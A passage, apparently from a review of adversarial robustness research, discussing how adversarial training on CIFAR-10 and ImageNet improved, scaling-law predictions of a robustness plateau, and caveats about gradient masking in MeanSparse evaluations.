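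These networks still train on multi-step gradient attacks, usually with the TRADES loss, so robust accuracy rose by more than 20 points without a fundamentally better solution to the inner maximization problem. The training recipes also changed in other ways, so the comparison does not show exactly how much each cause contributed, but failure to find the maxima was probably not the main obstacle.

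Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated the robust accuracy of adversarial training from network size, data and computation, and their scaling laws predict a plateau near 90%. People reached a similar limit in a small test, because some perturbations within the allowed range change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore probably fall short of 100% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

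Progress on ImageNet has been similar, though researchers normally use a smaller ε of 4/255 there. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM-trained ResNet-50 had 30.6% accuracy under PGD. By 2024, the best result for a large transformer under AutoAttack was about 60%. Amini and colleagues raised this to about 62% that year with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal activations. This can also weaken the gradients that an attack relies on, so the unmodified network's result is a more reliable measure of what adversarial training achieves.
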